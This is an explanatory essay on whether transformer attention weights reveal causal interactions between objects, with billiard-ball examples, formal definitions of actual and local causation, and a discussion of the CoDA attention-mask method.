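# Do attention weights in transformers reveal causal interactions between objects?

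## Attention, object-based models and causal graphs

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a set of vectors, called tokens, and mixes content between them in proportions called attention weights. Suppose each token describes one ball on a billiard table. Ball A is about to hit ball B, while ball C rolls along the far cushion and will touch neither. Suppose also that the transformer accurately predicts where all three balls will be a moment later. In its attention map, the table of weights between all pairs of tokens in a layer, C nevertheless has a weight of 0.67 in the update of B, while A has only 0.09.

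A billiards player would expect the opposite. The attention weights may not reflect which objects the network uses to predict B, or the network may use C for some reason unrelated to a collision. The accurate prediction is compatible with both explanations, so it doesn't show whether attention weights reveal causal interactions between objects.

Many researchers already use attention weights as if they revealed causal interactions between objects. In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) built a planner for self-driving cars that represents every nearby vehicle as a token, and they explain the planner's decisions by the vehicles that receive the most attention. *GContextFormer* (2025), a model that predicts the paths of vehicles, presents its weights as the importance of each surrounding vehicle. *IMPACT* (2026) turns the attention between image regions and the words for a handled object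 into an "interaction map", which it uses to steer training towards the regions where something happens.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, write that relevance estimates can help identify the objects behind a particular driving maneuver or decide which objects deserve more tracking effort. If the estimates are wrong, an engineer investigating a sudden stop will study the wrong car, and a planner that drops low-weight objects may drop the one it is about to hit. In more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes, they removed one object at a time, recorded how the planned drive changed, and compared the changes with the attention weights. The weights matched these changes well on straight single-lane roads, but less well on multi-lane roads and at intersections. They describe attention as a correlational indication of relevance, not a causal one.

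### One attention update

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer for machine translation, with pieces of words as tokens. The arithmetic is the same for billiard balls. The network multiplies each token by three matrices, whose entries come from training, and obtains a query, a key and a value. The query of the receiving token and the key of the sending token together fix the weight. The value is the content that travels. For receiver $i$ and sender $j$,

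$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $o_i$ is the update and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The fraction is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. For random vectors, the variance of the dot product grows with $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from.

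In the billiard table example, suppose the keys have four entries, so the divisor is 2, and B's query has a dot product of 2 with A's key, 4 with B's own key and 6 with C's key. The scores are then 1, 2 and 3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, which total 30.19. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.09 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.67 for C. If the values were single numbers, 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, the update of B would be 0.09 × 3 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.67 × 2 = 1.85.

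An attention weight is therefore a share of a total, and it depends on which other objects are present. If C is removed, the weight of A triples to 0.27, although neither A nor B has changed. An exponential is also never zero, so even for a ball that rolls freely and touches nothing, the weights on all the balls present, including itself, are positive and sum to one.

One such calculation is called a head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, because a single head would average different kinds of information together. The layer combines the eight outputs with another matrix. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, so content passes between tokens only in the attention step. Both steps have a residual connection, which adds the step's output to its input token, so the state of B reaches the next layer whatever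 the attention weights are. The original encoder stacked six of these layers, and from the second layer on, the token in C's place also holds some content from A and B.

"The attention map" of a model is shorthand for many tables of attention weights. PlanT 2.0, the newer version of the driving planner and the one that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested, has eight layers of eight heads, so it produces 64 tables for every scene. Getting one number per object requires merging them. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried averaging over the heads of the last layer, summing over all heads and layers, and multiplying the layers' tables together to follow content up through the network.

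### Objects as tokens

The easy way to get one token per object is to supply the object's state directly. Renz and colleagues describe each vehicle with six numbers: its speed, two coordinates of position, its orientation and the two dimensions of its bounding box. A linear layer expands these into a token. In their main experiments the simulator supplies the numbers, so we know which token represents which car. A billiard ball could be described in the same way by its position and velocity.

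A model given only video must first find the objects. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used encoder for this. An image network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A chosen number of other vectors, called slots, start with random values. Each feature divides one unit of weight among the slots, so the slots compete for it. Each slot is then updated using a weighted mean of the features, and the procedure repeats, three times in the paper's experiments. The slots settle on separate objects without any labels. On one dataset of rendered scenes of simple shapes, the resulting grouping of pixels scored 98.8 on an index where 100 is a perfect match with the true objects. On a second dataset it scored 91.3. A slot therefore usually holds one object, though the method does not guarantee this.

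This encoder also has attention weights, but they differ from the weights between balls. For each image feature, the encoder's weights sum to one across the slots. They show which pixels belong to which ball, but not whether one ball will hit another.

Once every object has a vector, a world model can go to work. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives the standard short form: the current state together with an action yields a prediction of the next state. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, let the model draw on a whole history $h_t$ and predict several steps ahead. Leaving out rewards, their formula is

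$$p_\theta(z_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t, a_{t:t+H-1}),$$

where $z$ is the modeled state, $a$ the actions and $H$ the number of steps. On the billiard table the action is a stroke of the cue, and it may be absent.

SlotFormer is a clear example with a transformer inside. Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022), in *SlotFormer*, feed it the slots of several past frames. It predicts all slots of the next time step, and those predictions then serve as input for the step after that. Training minimizes the squared distance between predicted and actual slots,

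$$\mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{s}^{\,n}_{T+k} - s^{\,n}_{T+k} \rVert^2 ,$$

averaged over $N$ slots and $K$ future steps, and with some encoders a second term compares the decoded pictures. Neither term mentions attention weights. Any setting of the weights that yields accurate slots is as good as any other, so to interpret them as interactions is a post hoc reading, a meaning that people attach after training to a quantity that training never pushed to have it.

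Wu and colleagues also used SlotFormer to plan in two-dimensional puzzles, where the player places a red ball so that a green ball will end up touching a target. They used the model's predictions to rank 10,000 candidate placements, then tried them in that order. If the model were wrong about which ball moves which, they would waste attempts on placements that fail. PlanT, by contrast, is mainly a planner. It imitates an expert driver's route and predicts the other vehicles only as a side task. Both models raise the same question about attention, but in PlanT the relevant weights run from other vehicles to the car's own plan.

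### Cause and effect on the billiard table

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the usual formal language. Each variable gets its value from an assignment

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the variable's direct causes, its "parents", and $U_i$ collects everything unrecorded, such as a speck of chalk on the cloth. A causal graph draws an arrow to each variable from each of its parents. For the shot in question, the next state of B depends on the present states of A and B, so B has an arrow from A and an arrow from its own past, and none from C. (Over a whole game any two balls might collide, and a graph of all possible effects would join every pair. The graph without the arrow from C is a local causal graph, which holds only for the present state.)

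An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms alone. If a hand holds ball C still, C no longer follows its own assignment, while A and B carry on as before. If the hand holds A instead, B stays where it is. Holding a ball still differs from observing that it is at rest. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the difference with open umbrellas, which are good evidence of rain even though closing them does not stop it.

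A counterfactual question is about something that has already happened. For example, after ball A hits ball B and B rolls through a gate, we can ask whether B would have gone through if A had not been there. To answer, we have to change only A and keep everything else about that shot the same, including the unrecorded $U_i$. Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, distinguished this from the hypothetical question of whether B *would go* through if A were not there. Participants watched clips of colliding balls in which a block in front of the gate sometimes moved. Counterfactual answers could take into account what the block actually did, and they differed from the hypothetical answers. When other participants judged whether A *caused* B to go through, their judgments closely matched the counterfactual answers, and the hypothetical answers did not predict them. In earlier experiments,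 Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, found that people judge two collisions very differently when the actual events are identical and only what would have happened differs. A record of the balls' motion is therefore not enough to determine what caused what.

The last concept is the confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither affects the other. If the billiard table leans slightly to one side, C's path bends, and B's path bends the same way once A has struck it. Someone who sees only the balls can estimate the slope from C's path and use it to predict B's. But holding C still doesn't change the slope, so B's path still bends. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across European countries. Storks might bring babies,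 babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and observations of the two quantities alone cannot distinguish these three graphs.

In language models, "causal attention" means only that later tokens are hidden, which enforces an order of reading and is unrelated to the causal interactions discussed above. Before the softmax, the network sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) explains in a footnote that the term refers to the built-in assumption that future inputs should not affect past ones.

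Work on object-based models also uses "causal" more loosely. In *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), causal attention is meant to focus an agent's decisions on the objects that matter for its task. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adopts this mechanism, which weakens attention to objects with a low "causality score", but notes that the scores are learned relevance weights, not independently identified causal effects. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) interpret their world model's attention as a soft map of predictive influence, and they too state that they do not claim to identify true causes.

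### Two questions about one weight

In the earlier example, C received a weight of 0.67 in the update of B. We can test whether this weight shows what the model's prediction depends on by deleting C from the input and running the network again. The test requires no physics, because the question is only about the network. If the predicted path of B changes, the weight was a fair guide to the network; otherwise, the prediction did not depend on C despite the large weight.

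*Does the model's prediction depend on what is causal in the world?* Answering this requires intervening on the billiard table itself. Suppose the network does rely on C, because C's path reveals the table's slope. If someone holds C still, the real B will curve as before, but the network, without that information, may predict that B goes straight. The attention map would then be right about what the network relies on but wrong about the table, where C doesn't affect B's path.

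An attention map that matches the physics may also be a poor guide to how the network makes its predictions. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) examines a model that predicts video in which a hand moves an object. In the deeper layers, the image patch of the moved object attends more to patches on the hand than to background or random patches. This agrees with the physical cause, but the study describes attention weights as indirect evidence and leaves open whether the heads with this pattern contribute to the prediction.

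The word "causal" can apply to either question, so results are easy to misread. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez remove a vehicle and measure the effect on the speed and path that PlanT 2.0 plans. Their reference is causal because it records what changes the model's output. If PlanT 2.0 slowed sharply for a parked car that posed no danger, that car would rightly count as relevant, because the experiment tests how well attention describes the planner, not whether the planner responds to the right cars.

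Good predictions don't guarantee that the model matches the causal structure of the world either. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates a standard result of causal inference for world models: a model that learns only to predict observed transitions can pick up correlations without learning how the system would evolve under other actions. Learning that takes further assumptions or interventions. A thousand more shots on the same leaning table would make the network better at using C, and nothing in that data would train it to stop using C.

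Checking a model against the world also requires knowing the true interactions, which nobody knows for real traffic. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026), a study of how surrounding vehicles influence predicted paths, names this lack of ground truth as a central difficulty and mentions earlier work in which people labeled road users as causal or non-causal by hand. The true interactions are easier to determine in simulated physics. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that where equations describe the actual mechanisms, one can read the causal structure directly from which variables enter which equation.

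## What it means for one object to affect another at a given moment

For a billiard table, a causal graph based on the equations has arrows in both directions between every pair of balls, because any two balls might collide at some point in a game. With 16 balls the graph has 240 arrows, but at most moments nearly all of them connect balls that aren't interacting. Checking an attention map against this graph is of little use, because a map that spread its weight evenly over all the balls would fit it perfectly.

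Philosophers distinguish general causal claims from claims about particular events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer" with the claim that a car's faulty brakes caused one accident. "Balls move other balls" is a general claim, but someone reading an attention map usually wants to know about a particular event, such as whether ball A is moving ball B now. Researchers have defined this kind of causation in several ways, and the definitions give different answers in ordinary physical situations.

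### Global and local graphs

Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, start from an exact rule for when a graph has an arrow. Under this rule, structural minimality, object $j$ is a parent of object $i$ exactly when some change to $j$ alone can change the next state of $i$:

$$j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i) \iff f^i(u, w, v_1) \neq f^i(u, w, v_2) \ \text{ for some } u, w, v_1, v_2 .$$

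Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two possible states of $j$, $w$ holds the states of all other objects, $u$ is the unrecorded noise and $f^i$ is the assignment for $i$. A single instance, however unlikely, is enough to connect $j$ to $i$ in the global graph, so the graph of almost any physical scene is fully connected or nearly so. Pitis and colleagues quote the statistician Andrew Gelman: "there are (almost) no true zeros".

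Pitis and colleagues give the example of a robot with two arms. The arms can touch, so the global graph needs an arrow from each arm to the other. Most of the time, though, the arms are too far apart to touch. Pitis and colleagues therefore restrict each assignment $f^i$ to the region $\mathcal{L}$ of states and actions in which the arms can't reach each other, then apply structural minimality again. Within $\mathcal{L}$, no change to either arm alters the next state of the other, so both arrows between the arms disappear. The result is a local causal model whose graph has two disconnected parts.

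This makes counterfactual questions cheaper to answer. To work out what would have happened if the left arm had started elsewhere, one needs only the left arm's assignment, provided the altered state is still in $\mathcal{L}$. One can also combine the left arm's half of one recorded step with the right arm's half of another and get a new, physically valid step. A thousand recorded steps yield up to a million combinations. (To find the local graph, Pitis and colleagues used a transformer's attention weights.)

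*Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast with three billiard balls. A static graph has to link all three. The paper's model builds a new graph at every time step and represents a collision as a separate node, called a "force", linked to the two colliding balls. The only arrow into the third ball comes from its own past.

The local graph depends on the region, which someone has to choose. In a footnote, Pitis and colleagues mention the trivial case of a variable that can be 0 or 1 but is always 0 in the region. The variable is constant there, so its arrows disappear. A region containing only the present state has no arrows, since nothing in it varies, while a region containing every state gives the global graph. Theph​rase "the local causal graph of the present state" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how far the region extends from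 the present state.

### Five definitions and a near relative

*Local conditional independence* is the definition behind the local graph. Object $i$ does not affect object $j$ in a region $\mathcal{L}$ if

$$S^j_{t+1} \perp V^i_t \;\big|\; \mathrm{Pa}(S^j_{t+1}) \setminus V^i_t,\ (s_t, a_t) \in \mathcal{L} .$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". The formula means that once we know the other parents of $j$ and that the present state and action lie in $\mathcal{L}$, knowing the state of $i$ does not further help us predict $j$'s next state.

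*A non-zero derivative* avoids the choice of a region by considering only tiny changes to the present state. Object $i$ affects object $j$ if

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial s'_j}{\partial s_i} \right\rVert_1 > \tau ,$$

where $s'_j$ is the next state of $j$ and the bars add up the sizes of all the derivatives. The table of these derivatives for all pairs of objects is the Jacobian. In principle the threshold $\tau$ is zero. In practice it is positive, because the derivatives of a trained network are almost never exactly zero. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, found a good threshold hard to set, because it varies between environments and sometimes between kinds of interaction in the same environment.

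*The null counterfactual* asks what would happen if the object were not there. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every object $i$ has a "null state" in which it is absent. They write $s \circ s_i$ for the present state with $i$ absent and everything else the same. Object $i$ interacts with $j$ if

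$$p(S_j = s'_j \mid S = s) \neq p(S_j = s'_j \mid S = s \circ s_i) ,$$

where $s'_j$ is the next state that $j$ actually reached. If ball B rolls off after a collision and would have stayed put without A, then A interacts with B. The definition needs only one alternative to the present state, which makes it easy to test. It also needs absence to make sense. We can easily imagine a billiard table without ball A, but it is less clear what the game would be like without the table.

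*Actual causation* is the definition from philosophy. Its simplest form is the "but-for" test that courts use, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern shows where this test fails with a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it clearly caused the damage.

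Halpern repairs the test by holding some other facts fixed. Let $X = x$ be the proposed cause, where $X$ may be several variables together, and let $Y = y$ be the outcome. Both must actually have happened. There must also be some other value $x'$ and a group $W$ of further variables, whose actual values are $w$, for which

$$Y_{X = x',\; W = w}(u) \neq y .$$

The left side is the value $Y$ takes in the causal model if we change $X$ to $x'$, hold $W$ at its actual value and leave the outside circumstances $u$ unchanged. Finally, no smaller part of $X$ may pass the same test. In the example, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because Suzy's rock would still hit the bottle without it.

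Because $x'$ can be any value, too many things count as causes. Chuck and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that pushes a block along a line while an obstacle sits behind the robot, out of the way. If the obstacle had been directly in front of the block, the block would not have moved. The obstacle's actual position therefore counts as a cause of the block's movement, and it would even if the obstacle were three million meters away. Philosophers call this the Queen of England problem. The Queen could have watered your flowers, so her failure to do so counts as a cause of their withering.

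The *functional actual cause* of Chuck and colleagues (2024) removes such causes. They divide all possible states into regions and label each region with the objects that matter there. Within a region labeled $X$, the objects outside the label, $C$, must make no difference to the outcome:

$$f_Y(s_X, s_C, u) = f_Y(s_X, s'_C, u)$$

for any two states of the region that agree on $X$. Many divisions satisfy this, so they choose the one with the lowest cost $\sum_k |\mathcal{I}_k|\,|b_k|$, where $|\mathcal{I}_k|$ is the number of states in region $k$ and $|b_k|$ the number of objects in its label. The labeled objects are the cause in a given state if changing them could also have changed the outcome.

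In one example, a mover stands at position 0, 1, 2 or 3 and an obstacle at 0, 1 or 2, giving 12 states. The mover advances by one unless the obstacle is in the next position, which happens in two states. Labeling all 12 states with both objects takes 24 labels. Labeling the two blocked states with both objects and the other ten with the mover alone takes 14, and the obstacle is then a cause only where it blocks the mover.

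Another division has an even lower cost, 12, and labels the two blocked states with the obstacle alone. It satisfies the equation only because the obstacle happens to stand in a different place in each of them. Chuck and colleagues exclude such coincidences by also requiring that the outcome stay the same for at least a set share of the possible states of the unlabeled objects. Somebody has to choose that share, just as somebody has to choose the region in a local graph or the threshold on a derivative.

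The *influence neighborhood* of Nam and colleagues, who built the world model Causal-JEPA, is similar to these definitions but has a different purpose. Suppose we hide the recorded history of object $i$ except for its earliest state, as they do when they train their model. The influence neighborhood $\mathcal{N}_t(i)$ is a smallest set of the remaining variables that predicts the hidden state as well as all of them together:

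$$p\big(z^i_t \mid Z_T^{(-i)}\big) = p\big(z^i_t \mid \mathcal{N}_t(i)\big) .$$

Here $z^i_t$ is the hidden state and $Z_T^{(-i)}$ is everything that remains visible. Nam and colleagues state that the influence neighborhood is not an estimate of an object's causes. It can include variables that are informative only because of a hidden confounder. It also ignores the direction of time. If B has just struck a ball, the ball's motion helps reveal where B was, so the ball can be in B's influence neighborhood even though B affected the ball.

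### Five hard cases

The definitions agree about a plain collision. The following cases are harder:

- **Near miss.** Ball A rolls past a resting ball B with five centimeters to spare. Does A affect B?
- **Support.** One block rests on another. Does the lower block affect the upper one?
- **Shared button.** Two robots press the same button at the same moment, each far harder than necessary, and a lamp comes on. Does the first robot affect the lamp?
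- **Hidden common cause.** Balls B and C roll in separate grooves of a leaning table, so they can never meet. Nobody has recorded the slope. Does C affect B?
- **Edge of contact.** Ball A rolls straight at a resting ball B, and the time step ends when they are a tenth of a millimeter apart. Does A affect B during this step?

For local conditional independence, we take the region to be all states in which every object is within one centimeter of its present position and all speeds are unchanged. The last row shows which objects a simulator would log as touching. For every row except the one for the influence neighborhood, we assume that we know the true physics, including the slope of the table.

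| Definition | Near miss | Support | Shared button | Hidden common cause | Edge of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local conditional independence (1 cm) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Non-zero derivative | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Null counterfactual | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Actual cause | Yes | Yes | Only both together | No | Yes |
| Functional actual cause | No | Yes | Only both together | No | No |
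| In the influence neighborhood | Possibly | Yes | One robot is enough | Yes | Possibly |
| Contact | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the near miss, A is an actual cause of B's staying at rest because A could have been somewhere else and hit B, the same reason as in the distant-obstacle case. Local conditional independence gives the same answer if the region is ten centimeters instead of one. The influence neighborhood can include A for a different reason. If B's position is hidden, A's undisturbed motion shows that B was not in its way.

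At the edge of contact, the derivative is zero because a small enough shift of A still doesn't produce a collision within the time step. But a shift of 0.2 millimeters does. If the balls are equally heavy and A travels at one meter per second, B then leaves at nearly that speed. The derivative at the present state doesn't capture this effect. Making the time step 0.2 milliseconds longer also brings the collision within the step, and every answer in that column then becomes yes.

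The derivative and the null counterfactual agree in all five cases, but they can disagree in others. Suppose a spring at its natural length connects two resting balls, so it neither pushes nor pulls them. Removing one ball would not change the other's state at the next moment. But the derivative is not zero, because shifting one ball slightly would stretch or compress the spring and move the other.

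Every row has the same answer for the blocks, but that answer depends on how we describe them. If the lower block sinks by a millimeter, the upper block sinks with it, so the derivative with respect to height is not zero. A small sideways shift of the lower block leaves the upper one where it is, so if the recorded states contained only horizontal positions, as seen from above, the derivative would be zero and the lower block would seem irrelevant. The null counterfactual would still reveal the lower block's effect, provided the record showed in some way that the upper block had fallen.

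The shared button is an example of overdetermination, where two causes are present and either would have been enough. Only removing both robots makes a difference, so neither interacts with the lamp under the null counterfactual as defined above. In an appendix, Chuck and colleagues (2025) extend their definition to sets of objects, which makes the two robots together the cause. The pair is also the cause under Halpern's definition, and each robot is "part of a cause". Halpern remarks that the things people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes. Under the original definition, which Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001, each robot is a cause by itself, because under it we can imagine that the other robot is not pressing.

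Chuck and colleagues (2024) give a similar example, in which a rocket launches if either of two thrusters fires. When both fire, the functional actual cause is the two thrusters together. The example also includes a bird that would ruin the launch from exactly one of about a thousand positions. The bird is an actual cause of every successful launch under Halpern's definition, but not a functional one. The functional definition also has a weakness when neither of two such switches is on, because two divisions of the states then have the same lowest cost and each makes a different switch the sole cause.

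Methods that assign one number to each pair of objects, whether an attention weight or the effect of a removal, handle overdetermination poorly because they have no entry for an effect that belongs to two senders together. The case of Suzy and Billy is easier in practice because their rocks arrive at different times. If Suzy's rock is removed in the short time step in which it hits, the bottle stays whole. Chuck and colleagues (2024) note that such cases don't come up in models that predict each time step from the one before. Shortening the time step doesn't help when two robots press at the same moment.

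Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining causation without counterfactuals. Orujlu and colleagues base their model partly on these "process" theories, some of which trace a conserved quantity such as momentum from one object to another. Both robots transfer momentum to the button, so both count as causes, regardless of what would have happened without one of them. A simulator's record of contacts is based on much the same idea, so the last row of the table has a plain yes for the shared button.

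For the leaning table, the answers would change if we had only recorded data and no knowledge of the physics. Pitis and colleagues assume that the noise affecting one object is independent of the noise affecting any other, and an unrecorded slope violates that assumption. In the data, C's path helps predict B's, so a statistical test indicates that B depends on C. The null counterfactual has the same weakness because its formula compares two ordinary conditional probabilities. Without C in view, we know less about the slope, so the probability of B's actual path changes even though C does not affect B. The version in the appendix of Chuck and colleagues (2025) is safer because it refers to an intervention that removes C, but applying it requires either a correct causal model or an experiment that actually removes the ball.

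### The definitions behind the experiments

Whether attention finds the interactions therefore depends on how we define an interaction. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition of causation is right, and thinks the best we can do is show that a definition is useful. Which definition is useful depends on the task. A robot that must determine which objects it can ignore for the next tenth of a second has little use for a definition that includes every distant obstacle, but an engineer reviewing a near miss between a car and a cyclist may want one that includes the cyclist.

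When Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed one vehicle at a time from driving scenes, they applied a null counterfactual to the planner's output.

Both papers by Chuck and colleagues compare attention with other methods in simulated environments where the true interactions are known. In the physical simulations the truth is based mainly on contact, for example between a robot arm and a block or between a paddle and a puck. Their artificial environments consist of vectors that influence each other according to random equations. Each equation contains a switch. In the 2025 version, sender $i$ enters the next state of receiver $j$ only when

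$$c_i^\top [s_i, s_j] > 0 ,$$

where $c_i$ is a fixed list of numbers and the brackets join the two states into one list. When the condition fails, the sender drops out of the equation. The truth in these environments is thus local conditional independence, with a region that the equations themselves define. Distance plays no part in them, so a method can't succeed by guessing that nearby objects interact.

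The competing methods define interaction differently from the ground-truth labels used to score them. One thresholds a derivative, another removes objects, and a third looks for functional actual causes. Some of their errors may be disagreements about the definition. Chuck and colleagues (2024) simulate a robot that pushes a block, and they count the robot as a cause whenever its movement would make it collide with the block. If the block is already jammed against an obstacle, it stays where it is with or without the robot, so a perfect null test would find no interaction and be marked wrong.

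A very light touch raises the same difficulty because it has almost no effect. When Chuck and colleagues (2025) selected training data for robots by detecting interactions, using their null test worked as well as using the simulator's true contacts, and sometimes better. They suspect the test helped by rejecting contacts that barely moved the target.

Nam and colleagues inspected attention patterns in a few simulated physics puzzles and found more attention on the physically relevant objects when they had trained the model with hidden objects. They did not compare their influence neighborhoods with known causal graphs. Under their definition, the attention patterns are evidence about which objects help the model predict, and those would include a ball that only reveals the slope of the table.

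## The argument for reading attention weights as interactions

Finding the relevant objects in a few physics puzzles doesn't guarantee that an attention map will also find them in the next scene. That would take a general reason why large weights should mark interactions. Researchers rarely spell one out, but their methods rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Information passes between object tokens only through attention.
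2. The size of an attention weight tracks the size of the sender's effect on the receiver.
3. A trained model attends only to what it needs for its predictions.
4. What it needs to predict an outcome is what causes that outcome.

If all four premises are true, a large weight on ball A in the update of ball B means that A affects B, and a tiny weight means that it doesn't. Premises 1 and 2 are about the network's arithmetic, premise 3 is about training, and premise 4 is about the world. The argument needs all of them. On the leaning table, for example, a model could satisfy premises 1 to 3 and still give C a large weight in the update of B, because C's path helps predict B's even though C doesn't affect B.

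### Attention as the only route between tokens

Premise 1 follows from the design of the transformer, which processes each token separately in every step except attention. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) build their method on this fact in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*. Each token must also start with information about only one object. Tokens that each describe one ball's position and velocity meet this condition, but a slot from an image encoder may already contain information about a neighboring object.

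In a network with several layers, content can travel from A to C by way of B, so no single layer's map shows every route. Multiplying the maps together accounts for the detours. Suppose ball A strikes B and B strikes C within one time step. In the first layer, the weight on A is 0.9 in A's own update, 0.5 in B's and 0.01 in C's. In the second layer, C's update has weights of 0.01 on A, 0.4 on B and 0.59 on C itself. The product of the two maps then contains, for the influence of A on C,

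$$\sum_k \alpha^{(2)}_{Ck}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{kA} = 0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.59 \times 0.01 \approx 0.21 .$$

Nearly all of it comes from the route through B. Residual connections add routes in which a token skips a layer, and a complete count has to include them.

### From weights to a mask of influences

Pitis and colleagues, who defined the local causal model, turned this product into a working method. CoDA, their technique for recombining recorded steps into new training data, requires knowing which objects are independent of each other at each step. Their procedure has five stages:

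1. They convert each object's state, and the agent's action, into a vector and feed the vectors to a stack of attention layers with one head each. For a version of the video game Pong they used two layers.
2. They train this network to predict the next state by minimizing the squared error. They add no penalty for spreading attention widely, because they found the softmax selective enough. (Lei and colleagues later added such pressure in their world model SPARTAN.)
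3. For a given recorded step, they take the attention map of every layer and multiply the maps.
4. They count every entry of the product above a threshold as an influence and set the rest to zero. The result is a table of ones and zeros, the mask, which serves as an estimate of the local causal graph.
5. They find groups of objects with no influences between them, swap a group from one recorded step into another, and compute the mask again. They keep the new step only if the same group is still independent.

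The mask is meant to approximate the Jacobian. Where derivatives exist, the true mask has a one exactly where the Jacobian is not zero. For an ordinary network of fully connected layers with weight matrices $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(L)}$, Pitis and colleagues prove in an appendix that

$$|J| \le |W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|$$

holds for every entry, provided the activation functions never have a slope above 1. A small change in an input reaches an output along many paths, and along each path the network multiplies it by the weights on the way. Some of these contributions may cancel, so the total can't exceed the sum of their absolute sizes. A zero in the product therefore guarantees that there is no influence.

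For the transformer, they put attention maps in place of the weight matrices and call each map an "approximate Jacobian", but they don't prove a bound. A short calculation shows how close the approximation comes. In one attention layer, the derivative of receiver $i$'s update with respect to the token $x_j$ of another object is

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_{ij}\left( W_V + \frac{(v_j - o_i)\, q_i^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_k}} \right),$$

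where $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term in the parentheses describes how the sender's content changes, and the second how the weights themselves change. (In CoDA small neural networks compute the values and keys, so their derivatives take the place of the two matrices.)

This is probably the best support for premise 2. The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, so a sender with almost no weight has almost no influence unless the term in parentheses is very large. In the earlier example, if the weights are held fixed, adding 1 to C's value raises B's update by C's weight, 0.67, while adding 1 to A's value raises it by only A's weight, 0.09. But the term in parentheses differs between senders and can exceed 1, so an attention map is not strictly an upper bound on influence. Premise 2 amounts to assuming that these differences are small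 compared with the differences between the weights.

Experiments on tabular data also support this reading. TabPFN is a transformer that fills in a missing column of a small table after receiving some complete rows, and it attends both between rows and between columns. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines the attention between rows and finds that, at layer 9, a vote weighted by each complete row's attention weight had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. Replacing the weights at that layer with equal ones cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, which is no better than always guessing the most common answer. Here the weights come close to describing what the model does, though the content they carry is unusually simple because each row votes for its own label.

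### What the mask was worth to an agent

Softmax weights are never zero, so CoDA's mask depends on the threshold applied to them. For Spriteworld, a simulation of bouncing shapes, Pitis and colleagues chose 0.05 by checking the mask's accuracy on validation data. For Pong, they had no true mask to check against and chose 0.02 "by inspection".

In Pong, the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded steps. The table gives its success rate in percent with those steps alone, and with an equal number of artificial steps added from one of two sources.

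| Recorded steps | Recorded steps alone | With steps predicted by the transformer | With steps recombined by CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 43.8 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 77.8 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 44.2 | 85.0 |

The same kind of transformer produced both kinds of artificial data. Its predictions were bad enough to harm the agent, but using its attention map more than tripled the success rate on the smallest dataset. Pitis and colleagues suggest that identifying which objects are independent is generally easier than predicting how they will move. This is encouraging for users of attention maps, but it is in tension with premise 3, the step from good predictions to meaningful attention.

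Recombining data also doesn't require a very accurate mask. In two tasks in which a robot pushes or slides objects, Pitis and colleagues replaced the attention map with a rule that objects more than 10 centimeters apart are independent. This crude rule roughly doubled how much the agent learned from each step. The improvement in Pong therefore shows that the mask was useful, but is only weak evidence that it was accurate.

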